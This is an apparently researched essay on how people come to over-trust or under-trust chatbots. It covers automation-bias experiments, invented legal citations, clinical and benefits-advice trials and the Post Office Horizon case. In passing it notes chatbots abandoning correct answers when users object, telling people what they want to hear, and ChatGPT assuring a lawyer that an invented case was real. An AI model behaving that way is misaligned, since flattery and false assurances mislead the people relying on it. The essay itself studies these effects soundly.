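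Experience with real computers is another strong explanation for the initial expectation, however. Calculators and spreadsheets almost never make arithmetic mistakes, so people can learn to expect accuracy from computers without watching science fiction. A user who expects the same of a chatbot is generalising to a machine that works differently. Writers may also have based their fictional computers on real ones, in which case fiction and over-trust could go together without one causing the other.

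Not everyone starts with a belief that computers are infallible. The students in Skitka's flight simulator underrated their automated aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions, so they relied on it without thinking it infallible, whatever they had seen in films.

### Chatbots modelled on fictional ones

Fiction could also influence users through the people who design chatbots. In TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI*, Beth Singler, who studies religion and technology at the University of Zurich, argues that designers of chatbot personas draw on familiar stories about AI and even use them as training material. If so, a chatbot may seem to fulfil an expectation that users got from the same stories.

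Fiction may shape real chatbots in two ways. Designers can deliberately imitate a fictional character. Amazon's executives have named the *Star Trek* computer as an inspiration for the voice assistant Alexa, and xAI announced in 2023 that it had modelled its chatbot Grok on the *Hitchhiker's Guide*. Models also learn from text that includes science fiction, so they may pick up how fictional assistants talk. This second influence is plausible but harder to demonstrate, because developers then train the models further to produce the manner they want.

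Singler also points out that an AI in a story usually has to communicate with the other characters. This reinforces people's existing tendency to treat communication as a sign of intelligence. In the same article, the novelist L. R. Lam warns that people may trust chatbots' answers too much and fail to check them. The article offers no measurements of either effect, and Singler does not think science fiction is to blame for how people respond to chatbots.

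A chatbot's resemblance to a fictional machine could even lower trust, depending on which story the user has in mind. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator, typical of Western stories, with Doraemon, the friendly robot cat of Japanese ones. Grok is modeled on the Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy, a fictional guidebook known for its errors.

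Chatbots also imitate fictional computers only selectively. HAL insists it can't be wrong and blames the crew when they disagree. Chatbots commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes, and many apologise as soon as a user objects, sometimes even when their first answer was right. In that respect they are more like the robot in "Liar!", which tells people what they want to hear.

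## How trust changes after a chatbot is seen to be wrong

A user who expects almost perfect answers from a chatbot will probably see it make a mistake eventually. In experiments with simpler automated aids, people who saw the aid make mistakes often switched to a less accurate human. High expectations can therefore cause over-trust at first and under-trust afterwards. But people switch only if they notice the mistakes, which is harder with a chatbot than it was in most of those experiments.

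### The perfect automation schema

In three experiments reported in 2002 by the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her co-workers, nearly 275 students searched pictures for targets with help from an automated or a human aid. The students tended to rely on themselves. When asked, they favoured automated aids over human ones, but in practice they were more likely to neglect the automated aid's help. Dzindolet's team suggested that people hold a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines will be nearly perfect, which makes a machine's errors stand out more than a person's.

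In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable one. Telling them why the aid might err increased their trust and reliance, even when the aid was not reliable enough to justify it.

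The schema combines high expectations of automation with all-or-none thinking, the belief that an automated system either works perfectly or is useless. Stephanie Merritt and colleagues (2015) wrote a questionnaire scale for each. In two studies with imperfect aids, people with more all-or-none thinking lost more trust after errors, but people with higher expectations did not. The two scales were only weakly related, so many people may expect a great deal from a machine and still forgive its mistakes.

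More recent evidence is less favourable to the schema. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, gave people a simulated X-ray task with support labelled as coming from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Participants trusted the expert most and the novice least. Their trust fell after errors and recovered when the errors stopped. They forgave all three about equally.

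### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion means abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey demonstrated it in five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first, 361 people and a statistical model forecast how well real business students had done, using the same information from the students' applications.

Some participants first saw the model's results on 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten more students. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own forecasts $1.38, but people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it.

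Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Yet even they were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its results, although in one study the difference could have been due to chance. The same thing happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so people were not simply defending their own judgment.

In another of the studies, 1,036 people ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers. They also estimated how many of the 50 ranks they and the model would each get exactly right.

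| Forecaster | Expected by people who had seen no results | Expected after seeing that forecaster's results | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| Participant | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

People who had seen the model make errors still expected it to make two and a half times as many exact forecasts as it did. Although they overestimated its accuracy, they used it less than they should have, since it forecast better than they did and their bonus depended on that comparison.

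Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in algorithms more quickly than in humans who make the same mistakes. Their confidence ratings support this. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing human results lowered confidence in the human in only one. In the table, however, the drops are more similar, with people halving their expectations of both the model and themselves.

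The effect on people's choices could also be modest. In the airline study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who had not seen its results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite. They gave participants identical advice, labelled as coming from an algorithm or from other people, and measured how far each participant moved towards it:

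weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, reads advice of 163 and changes the guess to 156 has moved 6 of the 13 pounds toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.46. In an experiment of this kind, 202 people gave an average weight of 0.45 to advice attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 to advice attributed to other people. The results were similar for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 and 0.21) and of romantic attraction (0.38 and 0.26). On average, 119 researchers asked to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment expected people to give the algorithm's advice less weight than advice from other people.

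People can prefer an algorithm to a person without over-trusting it. In a further experiment, participants knew that the algorithm's estimate drew on 314 people's guesses, but they gave it a weight of 0.34. If those guesses were about as good as their own, they should have given it a weight of nearly 1.

The main difference between the two sets of experiments is whether people had seen the algorithm err. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task but showed no past results, and 66% of participants bet on the model's estimate over their own. They note that people in the earlier studies who had not seen the model perform also preferred it or had no preference.

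When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% also chose the algorithm over it. People can therefore prefer an algorithm's estimate to a stranger's but still trust their own judgment too much to follow it. This overconfidence may explain why 70 American national security professionals, who made forecasts regularly, gave little weight to advice from any source and were less accurate than ordinary participants who received the algorithm's advice.

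### Errors that users never discover

Dietvorst and colleagues found it encouraging that people are more willing to rely on an algorithm when they haven't seen it make mistakes. This is worrying if the algorithm is a chatbot that is often wrong. Participants in the aversion studies saw the correct answer after every practice forecast, whereas chatbot users usually ask because they don't know the answer, and nobody tells them afterwards.

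Feedback on a chatbot's advice sometimes comes late, as with advice about a pension, and sometimes never comes. A person who buys the laptop a chatbot recommends, for example, won't find out how another would have performed. Users also have little reason to look further when a wrong answer reads well. Even when something goes wrong, they may blame their own prompt or the way they followed the advice.

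A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a user expects a chatbot to be right 95% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen 19 right answers and 1 wrong one. On the questions they now ask, it is right 75% of the time. After 40 answers, 30 of them right, a user who learned the truth about each would expect an accuracy of

(19 + 30) / (20 + 40) = 0.82

The table compares this user with others who receive less feedback.

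| What the user learns | Expected accuracy after 40 answers | After 400 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each answer was right | 82% | 76% |
| Nothing, and draws no conclusion | 95% | 95% |
| One error in five, counting the rest as right | 95% | 95% |
| No errors, counting every answer as right | 98% | Almost 100% |

With full feedback, the expectation approaches the true accuracy. Without it, more experience doesn't help. If a chatbot's error rate is e and the user discovers a share d of the errors, counting all other answers as right, their expectation eventually settles at

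1 − e × d

In the example this is 1 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 95%, no matter how long the user continues. Users who count unchecked answers as right are making a mistake, but it is an easy one to make because an undiscovered error feels the same as a correct answer.

Patchy feedback can also cause under-trust. Someone who checks only the answers that look odd will find a higher error rate than the chatbot's overall rate, and may wrongly assume it is typical. News stories about chatbots' worst mistakes can have the same effect.

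*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that repeated use cannot fully correct people's overestimates or underestimates of an AI system, because its true capability remains hard to learn. Feedback may still help. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people who received feedback and payment overrode more of the chatbot's wrong answers, while people without feedback stayed confident despite faulty advice.

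### How much people learn from feedback

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how far feedback changes people's expectations. The 240 participants used what appeared to be one AI assistant for three kinds of task, with ten questions each. The researchers scripted its answers to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and then estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

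The researchers compared each change in this estimate with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes:

change = (outcome − current expectation) / (n + t)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen, including the latest, and n is the number of earlier answers the person's initial belief counts as. The researchers estimated n by asking participants beforehand how a right or a wrong answer would change their minds.

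People changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule prescribes. In the example above, the user who saw 40 answers with full feedback would expect about 88% instead of the rule's 82%. This conflicts with the idea that people overreact to a machine's errors, but the result is an average over right and wrong answers, so people may still react more strongly to wrong ones.

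Expectations also carried over from one task to the next. A person who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues call this irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since a system that does badly at one task may well be poor in general. But the carry-over can mislead people when a system's abilities are as uneven as they were here.

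### Judging a machine by what people find difficult

When people have little feedback on a particular task, they may judge a chatbot as they would a person. Someone who can solve a hard equation can almost certainly add two small numbers, and someone who can't add is unlikely to solve the equation. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call applying this reasoning to machines "human projection".

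The test used 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5, a model that is now very old, solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but how hard a problem was for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. Participants nevertheless expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people found harder. For each additional percentage point of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of solving it by 0.32 points, about half the 0.65 points by which they lowered their estimate for a randomly chosen person.

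Their beliefs also changed as projection predicts. A failure on an easy problem lowered their expectations more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem raised them more than a success on an easy one.

Projection can produce over-trust as well as under-trust. In a second experiment, 117 participants repeatedly assigned problems to a human or to the AI and saw the results. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. After 60 rounds, participants chose who would handle each type from then on. The best choice was the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones.

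When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants chose it for both easy and hard problems. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", 15% did. Using the AI for everything was still a smaller mistake than using the human for everything. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, the AI alone would solve 66% and the human alone about 51%, while using the better of the two for each type would solve 72%.

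The most realistic test used Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some mistakes were more understandable than others. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice about where to install one, or about brands of baby food.

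Trust fell after both kinds of mistake, but it fell 75% more after the stranger ones. Of the parents who had seen the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the other parents. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second later used the chatbot, Dewey. That is about 6 and 15 people, so the evidence about real use is weak.

Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, so parents who gave up on it because of a strange mistake may have lost a good source. Strange mistakes are also less dangerous than plausible ones, because a parent who asks about car seats is unlikely to follow advice about baby food but could easily act on a plausible answer with one wrong detail.

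Other experiments find that people generalise poorly about AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which people were good at predicting a human's performance on one task from their performance on another, but poor at doing the same for a language model. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

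### Do people stop using a tool that fails at something easy?

A strange mistake can lower people's opinion of a tool without changing how much they use it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. Half of them saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and the rest saw it fail on the most complex.

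Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. They earned 50 cents if the diagram came out right. The computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Value of the chance at the same success rate | Average bid |
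|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Seeing more errors reduced the bids only slightly. Between the top and bottom rows, the value of the chance fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by 6 cents. Participants' doubts about their own instructions may have lowered their bids, but they don't explain why the bids fell so little. If participants had expected their instructions to work 60% of the time, which would explain the 27-cent bid, they should have bid only 15 cents after seeing five failures.

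The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to reduce use more than failures on hard ones. The average bids were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. A small effect is still possible, perhaps as large as that of seeing two more errors. People who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams may also have sensibly bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, which an average over all the new diagrams could hide.

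Failures on easy diagrams did lower participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them, slightly more than failures on hard ones did. They also reduced bids among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, but only in the group that saw five errors. Anthis and colleagues found this last result in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

The parents who saw Dewey's mistakes reacted more strongly, perhaps because they could not tell when it would misunderstand a question. The diagram tool's errors followed a regular pattern, and participants saw a summary of them. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unusual pattern of errors if it is clear to them, just as people accept that a calculator can't write a sentence.

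### From over-trust to under-trust

All-or-none thinking can turn over-trust into under-trust after a single error. Suppose a user considers only two possibilities: the chatbot works and is right 99% of the time, or it is broken and is right 50% of the time. If the user is 95% sure that it works, they expect an accuracy of 97%. After one wrong answer,

odds that it works = (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.01 / 0.50) = 0.38, a probability of 27.5%

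expected accuracy = 0.275 × 0.99 + 0.725 × 0.50 = 0.63

If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, this user over-trusts it by 17 points before the error and under-trusts it by 17 points afterwards. The user in the earlier example, who sees accuracy as a matter of degree, would lower their expectation only from 95% to 90% after a first error.

Six right answers in a row would restore the all-or-none user's trust, but only if they kept using the chatbot and learned that the answers were right. Someone who has given up on it sees no more answers, so their under-trust can last for years while the chatbot improves. Over-trust can also last if users don't learn that the answers they accepted were wrong.

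The evidence from language models and similar systems supports the first half of this account better than the second. People often follow wrong answers when nothing reveals the error, but their reactions to visible errors vary. In a betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), a few confidently wrong answers damaged trust in an AI system, and that trust recovered very slowly. Participants in the experiments by Biswas and by Anthis reacted less to errors than they should have. But everyone in the diagram experiment saw at least one failure, so it can't show the effect of the first failure, after which the perfect automation schema predicts the largest drop in trust.

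Chatbot users may also have less reason to abandon the system altogether. Dietvorst's participants had to choose one forecaster for a whole set of forecasts, while a chatbot's user can decide whether to rely on it for each question and can edit its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to the 2015 studies, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. A user who corrects one sentence in a chatbot's answer may therefore keep trusting the rest, including any errors they missed.

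## Over-trust at work: courts, clinics and welfare advice

Lawyers, doctors and benefits advisers know their subjects better than most chatbot users do, and their mistakes can get them fined or cost a client their income. They should therefore be harder to mislead than volunteers solving puzzles for a small payment. Courts provide the most public evidence, because judges who discover invented citations often write about them in decisions that anyone can read.

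### Invented citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over a knee injury filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers later told the court that he hadn't thought ChatGPT could invent cases. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it had said yes. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, citing "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court. They had continued to stand by the cases after the airline reported that it could not find them.

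Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected decisions like this one in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By late November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

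Most of the people who filed the invented material had no lawyer. Of the 1,492 American cases in the database in October 2026, Vaquill counted 885 (59%) involving people who represented themselves and 587 (39%) involving lawyers. People without legal training may not recognise an invented case. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that they often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer.

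Lawyers have less excuse, since looking up a citation takes about a minute. But the number of American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Most entries don't identify the tool. Of the 117 that do, about half name ChatGPT, but roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold specifically to lawyers. Such products usually search a legal database before answering, which reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in tools of this kind, though the tools may have improved since.

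A lawyer can also end up citing an invented case without opening a chatbot. In November 2026, two High Court judges in London criticised a senior crown prosecutor's explanation for citing a case that did not exist. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the case was understood to have come from an AI response generated during an internet search.

Courts usually impose milder penalties on lawyers than the ones that make headlines. Of the database's 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment, so more than half record neither. The median payment was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These figures can include the other side's legal fees. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes another case, in which a federal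 judge barred a California attorney from an insurance dispute in Massachusetts and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs.

How a lawyer responds when caught affects the penalty. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In June, the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also wrote that admitting the use of AI and apologising might have reduced the penalty. The size of a sanction is therefore a poor measure of how much a lawyer over-trusted the chatbot, because part of it may be for concealment.

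### What a count of discovered cases can show

Charlotin's database proves that invented citations reach courts in many countries, and that trained lawyers file some of them. It can't show how often AI produces them, because the number of recorded cases depends on three quantities that nobody has measured:

recorded cases = filings prepared with AI × share with invented material × share that a court discovers and discusses

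The number of entries added to the database each year can rise even as documents prepared with AI become less likely to contain an invented case. Suppose people file 100,000 such documents in one year, 1% contain an invented case, and courts expose half of those. The database gains 500 entries. If people file 200,000 the next year, 0.5% contain an invented case, and courts expose 80% of those, it gains 800, an increase of 60%.

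The quarterly count may now be falling. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the unfinished fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, which is plausible, but some of it may come from delays in finding decisions. The quarterly figures total 1,390, so the other 944 cases in the database should date from before 2026, yet it contained only 690 in mid-December 2025. Courts decided some of the additional 254 in the last two weeks of that year, but Charlotin probably added most of them late. Another 86 late additions for the third quarter of 2026 would bring it level with the first quarter's current figure.

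The database also includes some decisions in which one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it. Charlotin describes their inclusion as a judgment call. Other lists can have less strict standards. In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly but denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court did not determine where they came from. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), a tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence still listed generative AI as responsible.

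Counts for Britain differ for similar reasons. By October 2026, the barrister Matthew Lee had recorded 100 suspected or confirmed cases (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales that year involving undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. This was serious misconduct, but the officer was using the chatbot to persuade others, not over-trusting its facts.

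Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, "all things considered". The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, so the 361 entries for 2026 amount to about one for every 3,600 lawyers. Even if courts discovered only one instance in ten, the total would be small for a profession in which, as Hicks reports, most people use general-purpose AI tools at work. But invented cases are the easiest kind of AI error to prove. Hicks warns that AI can also cite a real case for a point it doesn't support, or rely on a decision that a higher court has set aside. If better models replace invented cases with errors like these, the number of entries will fall faster than the number of mistakes.

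### Physicians and planted errors

In medicine, researchers can plant errors, so they know how many there are. Qazi and colleagues did this in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as conventional medical resources.

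The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations shown to half of the physicians, and none into those shown to the other half. The errors were clinically significant, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored its differential diagnosis (the list of possible conditions), the evidence for and against each condition, and the proposed next steps.

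| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures come from the preprint. The adjusted differences are estimates from a statistical model, so they don't exactly equal the gaps between the averages. Each interval gives the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, and neither includes zero.

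The averages in the third column combine cases with good and bad advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, physicians still chose the right diagnosis about 90.5% of the time in the other three. For the overall average to be 76.1%, they must have been right in about 62% of the cases with errors, either because they resisted the bad advice or because they never saw it. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors must have lowered accuracy more among those who did.

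Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole difference to automation bias, but the trial can't establish this because no group worked without ChatGPT. Good advice may have raised physicians' scores above what they would have achieved alone, in which case some of the difference comes from help that the other group did not get. The trial also can't show whether the course made physicians more careful, since all of them had taken it.

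### When clinicians ignore good advice

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which tested a language model on real patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. The staff were clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and often work without a senior colleague to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to use the clinics' electronic records with a tool called AI Consult and 51 to use the records without it. They analysed the results of 9,347 patients.

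AI Consult worked in the background. Clinical officers typed their notes as usual while GPT-4o checked them (Michigan Public, 2026). One officer, Njeri, said the tool prompted her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist then confirmed the diagnosis.

Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they considered the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). The decisions that clinicians wrote down clearly improved with the tool, but correct antibiotic use and the treatment of high blood pressure did not reliably improve. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, did not reliably improve either. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data were compatible with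 anything from 13 fewer to one more.

The benefit may have been limited partly because the clinical officers often disregarded the tool. The experts examined 1,000 of its most serious alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. The clinical officers followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' choice unjustified in 71.6%. Some officers may have had good reasons they didn't record, such as a patient who refused a test, but under-reliance seems to have been a more common problem than over-reliance.

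A smaller trial with written cases also found a benefit. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2). They also took about two minutes longer per case, which would be a serious delay in a clinic like Penda's, where the median visit lasted 11 minutes.

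### Food-assistance advice in Los Angeles

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice, which neither the Pakistani nor the Kenyan trial did. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for public benefits. They answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, the American food-assistance programme once called food stamps. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status.

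Thirty-one caseworkers saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The researchers had set these suggestions in advance, so that each caseworker's chatbot was right on between 53% and 100% of the questions. They asked the caseworkers not to use Google, another chatbot or any other help.

Caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly without suggestions, 57% with suggestions from the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73% right), and 76% with suggestions from the most accurate (96% to 100% right). To separate the effects of right and wrong suggestions, the researchers looked at the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. The last column below shows the chatbot accuracy at which caseworkers would do equally well with or without suggestions, based on the reported averages.

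| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Incorrect suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

On the hard questions, a correct suggestion raised caseworkers' accuracy by about 35 points, and an incorrect one lowered it by about 19. On easy questions, correct suggestions raised accuracy by only 10 points and incorrect ones lowered it by 45, because most caseworkers would have known the answer without help. A chatbot that is right four times in five would therefore be very useful on hard questions and slightly harmful on easy ones.

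The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers classed each question as easy or hard by how well the caseworkers without suggestions had done on it. Some questions will have counted as easy because those few people happened to guess well, and others as hard because they guessed badly. This makes both the loss from bad suggestions on easy questions and the gain on hard questions look larger than they are. The table also includes only four easy questions.

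Caseworkers also often failed to follow correct suggestions. Even when the chatbot was right every time, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Someone who copied every suggestion from the worst chatbot would have scored 53%, slightly better than the average caseworker without one. Participants could not have known this. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04), and they followed a good chatbot about as often as a bad one.

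The experiment measured answers on a test, so no client lost benefits because of a wrong one. In a real office, a caseworker could look up the rule in a policy manual, which would help with both kinds of mistake. But the experiment's suggestions were tidier than a real chatbot's. A chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. On a subset of 89 questions, it got 85% right with multiple choice but only 76% when it had to write its own answers.

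### The Post Office and the presumption about computers

Institutions can also over-trust computers, and in England the law has encouraged this. Criminal courts there presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The best-known consequences involve an accounting system from the 1990s, so they show how institutions have treated computer output but are not evidence about chatbots.

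Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing the requirement. It considered the rule burdensome as computers became more complex, and thought that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, with effect from 2000. Courts could then presume that a computer had been working properly, as they already did for mechanical devices such as traffic lights.

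At about the same time, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in thousands of branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office usually treated it as real and demanded that the subpostmaster repay it. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud, false accounting and similar offences in cases connected with Horizon. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

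In theory, the presumption required the defence to produce only some evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that the system was reliable. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's known faults and did not disclose them properly, and the Post Office's helpline told many callers that nobody else was having problems. Even defendants who managed to challenge the system could lose. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, a computer expert for the defence questioned Horizon's reliability, but the jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison while she was pregnant.

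In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in a civil case brought by 555 claimants that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds more.

The presumption was only one cause of the convictions. The Court of Appeal blamed the Post Office mainly for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. Many subpostmasters also pleaded guilty, often to avoid a more serious charge, so no court examined the computer evidence in their cases. Restoring section 69 might not have prevented the convictions, since a witness who sincerely believed in Horizon could have certified that it was working. But the presumption let prosecutors treat a shortfall on the screen as proof of missing money, and it left the people with the least access to the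 system to find any fault in it.

The Ministry of Justice consulted from January to April 2025 on how to change the presumption. It wanted to focus on evidence that software generates. It proposed to leave out of the change material that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings, so that prosecutors would not have to prove that every phone was reliable. The presumption was still in force at the end of 2025.

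The presumption would be even less suitable for a chatbot. When Horizon displayed a false shortfall, the system had malfunctioned, but a chatbot can invent a court case while running as its developers intended. Evidence that it was working correctly would therefore not show that its answer was true.

### Expertise, workload and accountability

Expertise gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, while that of very experienced ones fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. So the most experienced readers lost less, but they still made mistakes on more than half of those images. (The system was simulated and was not a chatbot.)

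Experts may also gain less from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved less experienced physicians' diagnoses of rare blood diseases, but not those of specialists. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy. However, they averaged four years in the job, and the questions were deliberately harder than much of their daily work.

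Three-quarters of the caseworkers without suggestions got the easy questions right, so many of those who saw a wrong suggestion probably gave up an answer they would otherwise have chosen. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians tended to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, whereas laypeople were more likely to adopt it as their own. But physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a judgment. This timing effect may be part of the reason the clinical officers in Kenya, who wrote their notes first, so often disregarded good advice.

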